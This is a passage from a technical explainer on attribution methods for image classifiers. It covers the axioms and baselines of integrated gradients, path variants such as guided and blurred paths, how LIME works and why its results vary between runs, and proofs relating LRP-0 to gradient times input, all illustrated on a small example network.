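- **Sensitivity** has two parts. If the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel but have different outputs, that pixel must get a nonzero score. If the function does not depend on a pixel at all, that pixel must get zero.
- **Implementation invariance** requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their weights and layers differ.
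- **Completeness** and **linearity** carry over from the linear case. The scores must sum to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the output to be explained, and the scores for a weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry** applies to two pixels that can always trade values without changing the output. If they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores.

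Implementation invariance is the most contentious of these axioms. The argument for it is that attribution means dividing credit for an output among the inputs, and this definition does not refer to how the function is implemented. Training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and it would be odd if the explanation changed with them. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP violates this axiom.

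Gradients pass that test but fail the first part of sensitivity. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with 0 as the baseline, the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there. Image classifiers flatten in much the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually brightened photographs from black and recorded the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network. The score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

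### Adding up the gradients

The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so it doesn't reflect the rise in output between 0 and 1, but the gradients along the path from the baseline do. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point 2α moves from the baseline to the input. The derivative is 1 on the first half of this path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

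Integrated gradients does this for all pixels together. It moves along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), which with a black baseline is the same picture at increasing brightness, and sets

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into a pixel's distance from the baseline and its accumulated gradients. The baseline problem discussed below comes from the distance, and the noise comes from the accumulated gradients.

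Completeness takes three lines to prove. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) on the right. This implies the first part of sensitivity. If only one pixel differs from its baseline value, all the others score zero, so that pixel's score equals F(x) − F(x′).

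The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the original paper gave. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that it works if F cannot change faster than some fixed rate and has a derivative at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two inputs are equal at every point and the derivatives do not exist. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how it computes the maximum. If it uses ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, x₂ gets all the credit. If it uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ with the same slope, x₁ gets all the credit. In this corner case, the computed scores break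 both symmetry and implementation invariance.

In the example network, the image is (2, 1, 1), so the path from a black baseline is (2α, α, α). Without the bias, h₁ = ReLU(2α − α) = α, so h₁ is active from the start. The gradient is (1, 0, 1) along the whole path, and multiplying it by the pixel values gives the map (2, 0, 1).

With the bias of −0.5, h₁ = ReLU(α − 0.5) is active on only half of the path:

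| Part of the path | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Slope for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α below 0.5 (h₁ off) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| α above 0.5 (h₁ on) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average slope | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average slope times pixel value | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The map (1, 0.5, 1) sums to the output of 2.5, unlike the (2, 0, 1) that LRP-0 and gradient times input give. It gives x₂ a score of 0.5, although sensitivity and removal both give this pixel a zero. The pixel gets credit because it would raise the output in a darker version of the image, where h₁ is off. Integrated gradients therefore explains one image partly by how the network treats other images, which may not have been in its training data.

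### The sum used in practice

For a real network, software replaces the integral by an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k = 1, …, m.

Approximating the integral in m steps takes m gradient computations and needs no special rule for any type of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. By completeness, the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the user can compare their total with this difference and increase m if the two are too far apart.

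The check can miss errors that offset each other. With five steps, h₁ in the biased example is active at three of the five points, so the map is (1.2, 0.4, 1). Its total of 2.6 is only 4% too high, but the scores of x₁ and x₂ are each off by 20%.

Current practice stays close to the original method. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through the concepts they detect, uses a black baseline and 50 to 300 steps. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 200 steps, which took about one second per image on a recent Nvidia processor.

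### How far the uniqueness claim holds

The completeness proof holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, not just the straight line. Each path defines its own attribution method, and the results can differ greatly. Lerma and Lucas point out that for the product x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path in the unit square and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each pixel 1/2, which avoids the double counting that removal produced. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ also satisfies completeness, but it assigns the entire score to x₂.

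Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. They first used a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project to conclude that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. They then argued that only the straight line also preserves symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues allowed one exception, averaging over several paths. The Shapley–Shubik method switches pixels from baseline to image one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), it gives each input 1/2, while integrated gradients gives the full 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller and so determines the minimum. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Their stronger objection is that averaging over all orders is impractical, since an image of 100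 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders.

Both steps of the argument needed repair. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that Friedman's setting assumes more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption suits a classifier, in which a pixel can count against a class. Without them, the theorem fails. A path that overshoots and turns back satisfies all the listed axioms, but it can give negative scores even when no pixel ever lowers the output. No average of paths that move each pixel in one direction can do this. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that rules out such scores. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over one-directional paths, which include both integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik.

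The symmetry step fails for the simpler reason that the axiom constrains the path only when two pixels have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight whenever two pixels match in this way and curved otherwise, though they call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make integrated gradients unique again among methods that use one-directional paths by adding affine scale invariance, under which changing a pixel's units or zero point does not change its score. They also give other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.

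The uniqueness claim can be made rigorous, but with more axioms than the original paper used, and it is less obvious that an attribution method must satisfy the added ones. Symmetry may not suit images either. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) observe that the axiom ignores where pixels are and seems to make sense only for inputs without geometry, a notable concession because Sundararajan helped make the original argument. The theorems also take the baseline as given, so they cannot help with choosing one.

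### The choice of baseline

A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero however the network uses it. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale score zero even if the network uses them to recognize the animal. A baseline of another color causes the same problem for pixels of that color.

In the running example, suppose pixels range from 0 to 2 and the baseline is white, (2, 2, 2), for which the network without the bias outputs 4. The map becomes (0, 0, −1). It satisfies completeness, since the scores sum to −1 and the output falls from 4 to 3, but x₁ goes from the highest score to zero because it is already white.

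Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. This can be defended, because the method explains why the output differs from the output at the baseline, and those pixels did not change. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame in a similar way, by imagining the cause to be absent. They recommend a baseline that has an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself, and that contains no signal of its own. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have a near-zero score for "elephant", but its features would contaminate the map. A black image usually meets both conditions. The defense seems sound for explaining a difference from the baseline, but someone who asks why the network said "killer whale" probably wants the explanation to cover the black parts of the whale too.

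Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives:

- The **maximum-distance baseline** sets each pixel as far as possible from its actual value. This removes the blind spot, but the baseline then contains a great deal of information about the image and hardly represents absence.
- A **blurred baseline** removes detail while keeping the broad colors. Pixels that resemble their neighbors change little under blurring, so they tend to get low scores.
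- A **noise baseline** draws pixel values at random, either uniformly or around the actual values. Some of them will match the image by chance, which leaves scattered blind spots.
- **Averaging** over many baselines smooths out such accidents. Expected gradients does this by repeatedly drawing a baseline, often a training image, together with a random point on the path to the picture. The scores then sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines, but it takes more samples to reach a stable total.

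Noise can also add features that the image does not contain. Xu and colleagues attribute spurious marks in a map for "starfish" to this effect.

Sturmfels and colleagues tried to rank the baselines by replacing the top-scored pixels in 1,000 images and measuring the drop in the logit, but they did not name a winner. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines, while the blurred baseline did especially well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. Such a test has to replace the missing pixels with something, and it may favor the baseline that resembles the replacement.

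The best baseline also varies with the type of image. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured how well attribution maps separate the region marked by human annotators from the rest of the picture, where a score of 0.5 is chance. On everyday photographs from ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with the average of black and white, and 0.689 with the average of two random baselines. On retina scans the ranking was reversed, and the same baselines scored 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791.

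Recent work has mostly tried to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) describes three common approaches: averaging over baselines, constructing sets of them, and weighting the candidates. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes the third approach, using a fitness score to weight black, white, the image's median color, the average color of its corners, and random noise.

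*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead chooses a baseline to suit the question. It explains classifiers of pathology slides that take numerical summaries of tissue patches as input. An all-zero summary may have an unintended meaning for such a classifier, and the dataset average leans toward the more common class. For a slide with a tumor, the method therefore uses patches from tumor-free slides as the baseline. The resulting map explains why the classifier favored tumor over healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know, though it is a narrower question than why the score is high.

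Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the baseline and the path along with the map. Even a baseline described as "zero" can be ambiguous, because many programs first shift pixel values so that their average is zero. An array of zeros then represents an average color, not black.

### Noise along the path

Maps from integrated gradients often have specks scattered over the background. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace some of them to the way gradients accumulate. In one of their examples, the output hardly changes once the image reaches 30% of its full brightness, but the gradients remain large for the rest of the path. At each step, the contributions of different pixels nearly cancel in the total, but each pixel's own contributions build up over the path because the gradients at successive steps tend to point in similar directions. Completeness does not prevent this because it constrains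 only the sum over all pixels.

One remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting maps. (Another method, XRAI, adds up the scores within regions.) Kapishnikov and colleagues change the path instead. Their guided integrated gradients starts from the baseline and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
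3. Move only those pixels toward their final values.

The path is thus meant to avoid places where irrelevant pixels have steep gradients. It can stray far from the straight line, so an optional setting forces it back to the line at fixed points called anchors. Completeness still holds, but linearity is no longer guaranteed because two models and their sum may each have a different path.

To test the guided method without human labels, Kapishnikov and colleagues followed 10,000 closed loops that started at an image, passed through random points and came back. Every pixel's score averages zero over all possible loops, since each loop has a reverse that cancels it. The guided method's squared deviation from zero was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than that of straight lines, depending on the network. This is good evidence that its scores depend less on the route, but it does not show that they identify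 the pixels the network used.

Xu and colleagues start from a completely blurred version of the image and gradually sharpen it, so the user does not have to choose a separate baseline. Under their conditions, Gaussian blur is the only filter that never creates new light or dark spots. The path also shows at what level of detail the network recognizes an object. Most of the score for "steel arch bridge" appeared while the image was still quite blurred, while most of the score for "maltese dog" appeared only when the image was nearly sharp. For "eggnog" in another picture, their map highlighted the label on the container, while the other methods highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports their map.

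Kim and colleagues also build a path from coarse to fine detail, but without blurring. They treat the difference between image and baseline as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, which tend to hold the main shapes, and fine texture later. This spectral path takes about 16% longer to compute than the straight line.

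The table compares the variants on four tests. The first two come from the annotation test of Kapishnikov and colleagues, with a black baseline for the methods that need one. In the third, Kim and colleagues average the classifier's confidence as pixels are added in order of their scores, do the same as pixels are removed in that order, and take the difference between the two averages. For the fourth, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured how well the maps overlap with outlined lesions in 500 skin images. Higher numbers are better on every test, but they are comparable only within a column.

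| Variant | ImageNet, annotated objects | Retina scans | ImageNet, adding and removing pixels | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.655 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.061 |
| Guided path, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.251 | 0.097 |
| Guided path, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 | – | – |
| Blurred path | 0.662 | 0.830 | 0.312 | 0.098 |
| Straight path with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 | – | 0.117 |
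| Spectral path | – | – | 0.342 | – |

The straight path comes last in three of the four columns, which supports the complaint about noise. But Aksoy used only 25 steps, near the bottom of the recommended range, so numerical error may explain part of the low score there. Kim and colleagues also tested two methods that use a generative model to keep the path among realistic images. These scored 0.150 and 0.160, about the same as the straight path, which suggests that unrealistic images along the path are not the main problem.

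The retina column is a reason not to treat any variant as a general improvement. Among the variants, SmoothGrad ranked first on annotated ImageNet objects and the guided path without anchors ranked second, but both did far worse than the plain method on the retina scans. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that smoothing is a poor strategy where the evidence is sparse. Kim and colleagues caution that the mathematical case for their path does not guarantee faithful attributions, and they note that the straight line has no such guarantee either.

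## How LIME explains a prediction with a simpler model

Integrated gradients works only for classifiers with useful gradients. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, does not have them because its output changes in jumps and is flat in between. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, point out that integrated gradients would give every pixel a score of zero for such a model. Even when a network has useful gradients, a user who can only submit pictures and see the results cannot compute them.

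LIME needs only the classifier's outputs for partly masked copies of the image. It fits a simple surrogate model to those outputs and uses the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

### The case for a surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, which often has the same flaws as the training data. One of the researchers' text classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects.

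"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, argues that an explanation can reveal a flaw in a model only if people can understand it. People can't readily interpret a linear model with hundreds of nonzero weights or a list of 150,528 derivatives. The explanation may therefore use different features from the model. A network takes in color values, but its explanation can refer to patches of the picture.

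The explanation must also match the model's behavior near the image being explained. A short formula cannot imitate a deep network on every picture, but it may do so on variations of a single one. The user also needs an explanation specific to this image, since a feature that matters for most pictures may not matter here. Finally, the method should treat the model as a black box, so that it works for any classifier, including future types, and lets people compare different models in the same terms.

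Ribeiro and colleagues turn these requirements into an optimization problem. For an image x and a classifier f, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

L is the surrogate's error in imitating f, πₓ gives more weight to errors on pictures close to x, and Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of nonzero weights. To check LIME's explanations, Ribeiro et al. trained text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction. The explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

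### From superpixels to coefficients

The image version of LIME has six steps. The settings below are the usual defaults given by Garreau and Mardaoui and in the LIME package documentation.

1. **Segment the picture.** An algorithm called quickshift treats each pixel as a point with three color coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups nearby points into superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui got about 60 superpixels per photograph on average.
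2. **Mask regions at random.** The program makes 1,000 copies of the picture and switches off each region of each copy with probability 1/2. It fills a switched-off region with the region's own average color. For each copy, it stores a list z of ones (present) and zeros (masked).
3. **Query the classifier.** The program runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability y of the class.
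4. **Weight the copies.** The weight depends on the cosine distance between z and a list of ones. If m of d regions are masked, this distance is 1 − √(1 − m/d), and the weight is π = exp(−distance²/(2ν²)) with a width ν of 0.25.
5. **Fit a linear model.** Weighted ridge regression finds the intercept β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimize Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² plus a small penalty on large coefficients.
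6. **Display the result.** The program highlights the five regions with the largest positive coefficients.

The original paper described a slightly different procedure, which grayed out the masked regions and selected a fixed number of regions (ten in the image example) before fitting their weights. The paper also suggested Euclidean distance for images. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes at the time. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports 4.4 seconds for a later version of Inception on a modern graphics processor.

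Even with the weights, LIME is less local than its name suggests. With 60 regions, about 99% of the random copies have between 20 and 40 regions masked. A copy with 20 masked regions gets a weight of 0.76, one with 30 gets 0.50, and one with 40 gets 0.24. LIME therefore fits its simpler model almost entirely to copies with a third to two-thirds of their regions masked. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that the distance between an ImageNet photograph and its masked copies was typically about 0.7 times the distance between the photograph and an all-black image.

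### Huskies, wolves and snow

To test whether LIME helps people notice a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one. It learned to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged whether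 each answer included snow or the background as a possible cue.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is better evidence than most user studies offer, because the experimenters knew the right answer. But no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The classifier's reliance on snow also suited LIME, since snow fills whole regions that LIME can mask.

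### Eight masks on the example network

LIME can try every possible mask on the small example network, since three pixels allow only eight. This example treats each pixel as a region, replaces masked pixels with zero, gives all eight copies equal weight, and leaves out the ridge penalty.

| Pixels kept | Output, no bias | Surrogate, no bias | Output, bias −0.5 | Surrogate, bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
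| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| x₁, x₃ | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.75 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| none | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, a pixel's coefficient is the average output when the pixel is present minus the average output when it is masked. Without the bias, the outputs average 2.5 with x₁ present and 1 with it masked, so its coefficient is 1.5. The full map is (1.5, 0.5, 1) without the bias and (1, 0.5, 1) with it.

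Masking x₂ alone leaves the output at 3, yet LIME gives this pixel a score of 0.5. As long as x₁ is present, x₂ makes no difference, because it lowers h₁ by as much as it raises h₂. When x₁ is masked, h₁ is zero anyway and x₂ adds 1 to the output. The score of 0.5 is the average of these two effects.

The surrogate is wrong even about the image it is meant to explain. Its intercept is 0.25, so without the bias it predicts 0.25 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.25 for the full image, but the network gives 3. It is off by 0.25 on all eight copies, because a linear model cannot reproduce an effect of x₂ that depends on whether x₁ is present, and the regression spreads the resulting error evenly.

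### What the coefficients settle on

A photograph has far too many possible masks to try them all, so LIME uses a random sample of masked copies. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, as the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the picture and the settings. These values are linear in the classifier, so the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model.

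The proof does not cover LIME as people use it, because the number of copies it requires for a given accuracy grows with d⁷·exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of regions and ν is the width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor is about 6 × 10²⁷, whereas LIME makes 1,000 copies by default. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many regions or the width is small, and the coefficients may well settle with far fewer copies.

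They also work out the fixed values for a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If masked regions turn black and the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1 and all others score 0, as one would hope. If the shape spans p superpixels, each of them scores about 1/2^(p−1).

When the copies have equal weights, this follows from the averages. The detector fires only if all p regions are present, which happens in 1/2^p of the copies. It fires in 1/2^(p−1) of the copies that keep a given one of these regions and in none of the copies that mask it. The region's score is the difference between these two fractions, 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 copies, and the coefficients matched the theory.

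The division of importance is even, as they describe, but for more than two regions the shares no longer add up to the output of 1. The table gives the sum of the shares and R², the fraction of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces, again for equal weights.

| Superpixels that contain part of the shape | Score of each | Sum of scores | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
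| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 0.16 |

LIME therefore does not satisfy completeness, although the scores in the small example happen to sum to the output. The scores also depend heavily on the borders between superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui note that if even a tiny part of the shape falls in a second superpixel, the score of the first is halved. They also found that, for smoother models, LIME's scores resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

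### Different results from run to run

*Green LIME* (2025) lists instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. A picture with 60 regions has about 10¹⁸ possible masks, and each run tries a different random 1,000 of them. *SAM* (2020), a study of how explanation methods respond to their settings, found that LIME's maps often change with the random seed and the number of copies, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method "fairly robust to sampling noise". According to *BayLIME* (2020), LIME spends most of its running time querying the classifier. Using fewer copies is the obvious way to speed it up, but this makes the results vary more between runs.

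Estimates of how much LIME's explanations vary between runs differ widely. Tan and colleagues explained 100 ImageNet pictures with ten random seeds each and compared the 20 top-ranked regions. Even with more than 2,000 copies of each picture, two runs shared only about 11 of their 20 regions, or about 40% of all the regions that either run selected. Lindl and colleagues also ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures, but measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the ten most important regions. The agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

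The two studies used different networks and measures, but the weights may matter more. Tan and colleagues blame the instability on tiny weights. In their formula, masking a single region lowers a copy's weight to about 10⁻⁷, and masking ten of 20 lowers it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients toward zero, where small chance differences decide the ranking. But their formula uses Euclidean distance, as the original paper suggested for images. With the package's default cosine distance, a half-masked copy has a weight of 0.50. Their explanation therefore seems right for their formula but may not apply to LIME's usual settings.

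*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the random seed or choosing the masks by a deterministic rule. This makes a result repeatable, but a different seed could still have produced a different map. Running LIME with several seeds is more informative because it shows which regions keep their rank, though each extra run requires another 1,000 queries.

Tan and colleagues propose adding random noise to the whole picture instead of masking regions. This gave stable maps with only 200 to 400 copies and does not require a replacement color. They show that fitting a linear model to the noisy copies is equivalent to SmoothGrad if there is no ridge penalty, and that the fit approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. Unlike masking, which measures the effect of removing parts of the picture, this method measures sensitivity to small changes.

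### Pictures the classifier has never seen

The doubt Sundararajan and colleagues had about deletion tests also applies to LIME. The class probability may drop because of the flat patches of color rather than the missing evidence.

The default fill color also has the opposite problem. Superpixels are patches of similar color by design, so replacing one with its average color may barely change it. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for a linear model, a region's coefficient is the sum of weight times the pixel's difference from the fill color. A perfectly uniform region therefore scores zero, however large its weights are. In the example network, each region is a single pixel and equal to its own average. All eight copies would be identical to the original, and every score would be zero. (The package lets the user choose another fill color, though its documentation for that setting consists of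 the word "TODO".)

Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills for the masked regions, including black, the average color of the whole image, and the average color of neighboring regions. On a picture of a band-aid, none of them made the band-aid the most important region. Its outline can still reveal it when its contents are masked. When they filled the masked regions with LaMa, an inpainting network that generates plausible content from the surroundings, the band-aid ranked as the most important region.

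Lindl and colleagues measured how unusual the masked pictures are by comparing the activations these pictures produce inside a classifier with those produced by real photographs. The distance between the two distributions was 30.5 for average-color masks and 6.7 for the inpainting network LaMa. An older inpainting network scored 56.5, worse than the average-color masks, so inpainting is not always more realistic.

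Realistic fills improved the pictures more than the explanations. Lindl and colleagues cropped each picture to its highlighted area and scored the explanation by how small the crop was and how confidently the network still recognized the class. The average score improved from −1.63 to −1.82 (lower is better), equivalent to a crop about one-sixth smaller at the same confidence. Each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4, and agreement between runs fell to 0.852, perhaps because the content of a filled region depends on which other regions are missing.

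Inpainting can also put back what it is supposed to remove. In a picture of rose hips, the mask left thin traces of the fruit along its edges, and LaMa redrew the fruit from them. Extending the mask by eight pixels prevented this. Legitimate context could have the same effect. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, an inpainting network will probably replace masked water with more water when some is still visible, and the water will seem unimportant.

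### How well the surrogate fits

A surrogate that poorly imitates the classifier explains very little, even if its map looks convincing. Tan and colleagues found that R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, so the surrogate predicted nearly the same probability for every copy. Their distance formula may again be partly responsible, but the fit can also be poor without it, as with the shape detector. If the detector's shape covered ten superpixels, only about one copy in 1,000 would keep the whole shape, and LIME would have almost nothing to fit. Real classifiers usually lose confidence more gradually, which gives LIME more to fit.

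Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even near the image. They reply that LIME can measure how poorly the linear surrogate fits. Along with the coefficients, the software calculates R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original image, which the user can compare with the classifier's.

This is an advantage, but the display of highlighted regions does not include R², so a user has to look for it. Even a high R² is not conclusive. In the example network without the bias, R² is 0.93 although the surrogate is wrong on every copy, and the map (1.5, 0.5, 1) does not show that the effect of x₂ depends on x₁. R² also does not protect against deliberate deception, since a developer can build a model that misleads LIME.

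### What regions cannot express

LIME first divides the image into regions called superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that the regression uses only the presence or absence of these regions. If a superpixel contains both the edge of a dog's ear and some of the grass behind it, LIME cannot separate their effects on the prediction, however many altered copies of the image it uses.

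Other properties do not belong to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Masking patches cannot explain this prediction, because the color tone covers the whole picture. They say that every choice of readable units has some drawback of this kind. The package lets users supply their own segmentation, which helps when the regions are badly drawn, but explaining the "retro" label would require a different kind of change to the picture, such as restoring its normal colors.

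## When the three methods give the same answer and why they otherwise differ

On the example network without a bias, LRP-0 and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give the map (2, 0, 1), while LIME gives (1.5, 0.5, 1). With the bias of −0.5, integrated gradients and LIME both give (1, 0.5, 1), and LRP-0 gives a different map. Three short proofs explain most of this pattern. LRP-0 equals gradient times input in any ReLU network, which includes many ordinary image classifiers. The same result for integrated gradients also requires a network without biases, and for LIME it requires a linear model. Ordinary classifiers are rarely bias-free or linear.

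### LRP-0 is gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Not Just a Black Box* by showing that the denominators of the LRP formula cancel from one layer to the next. The proof below follows Ancona and colleagues and works down the network one layer at a time. Let gⱼ = ∂f/∂aⱼ be the derivative of the logit with respect to the activation of neuron j. We show that the relevance Rⱼ equals aⱼgⱼ for every neuron.

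1. The claim holds for the output neuron, because its relevance is f and its derivative with respect to itself is 1.
2. Suppose it holds for the neurons k of some layer, so that Rₖ = aₖgₖ. Write zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ for the sum that neuron k receives, including its bias. LRP-0 then gives each neuron j in the layer below Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ/zₖ) · aₖgₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ/zₖ) · gₖ.
3. The ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, which is also the ReLU's derivative. The sum is therefore the chain rule for gⱼ, and Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ.

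The argument still holds with max-pooling if the largest input receives all the relevance, because the pooling output's derivative is 1 with respect to that input and 0 with respect to the others.

Sarpong and Commey list the absence of biases as a condition for this result. The proof also works with biases, as long as each bias counts as an input and keeps its own share of the relevance. The equality fails if the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, as some published formulas do. In the biased example, h₁ would then pass all of its relevance, 0.5, to the pixels as +1 and −0.5, and the map would be (1, 0.5, 1).

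That map is the same as the one from integrated gradients because, when a neuron directly above the pixels has a zero or negative bias, its average slope between black and the image equals its activation divided by the sum of its contributions. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose in the same paper, extends this idea to deeper networks by comparing every neuron's activation with its value for a baseline image. Ancona and colleagues found that one such backward pass usually comes close to integrated gradients. The match is not exact because the chain rule does not hold for average slopes.

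The proof also depends on the activation function. For other functions, LRP-0 still uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, which can be far from the slope. At an input of 0.01, a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, has a slope of about 0.25 but a ratio of about 50. On digit classifiers with sigmoids, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon failed to produce meaningful explanation maps.

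Most LRP heatmaps of photographs come from composite LRP, to which the equality does not apply. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that LRP matches gradient times input at γ = 0 and empirically moves closer to Shapley values as γ grows. Findings about gradient times input therefore apply to LRP-0, but we can learn little from them about LRP as people normally use it.

### Integrated gradients without biases

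If no layer has a bias, multiplying the image by a positive number α multiplies every activation by α, because ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). The logit therefore satisfies f(αx) = α · f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x),

so the gradient of the darkened image is the same as the gradient of the original. Along the path from a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients averages identical numbers and returns xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It is then the same as gradient times input and LRP-0, and a single step gives the exact integral.

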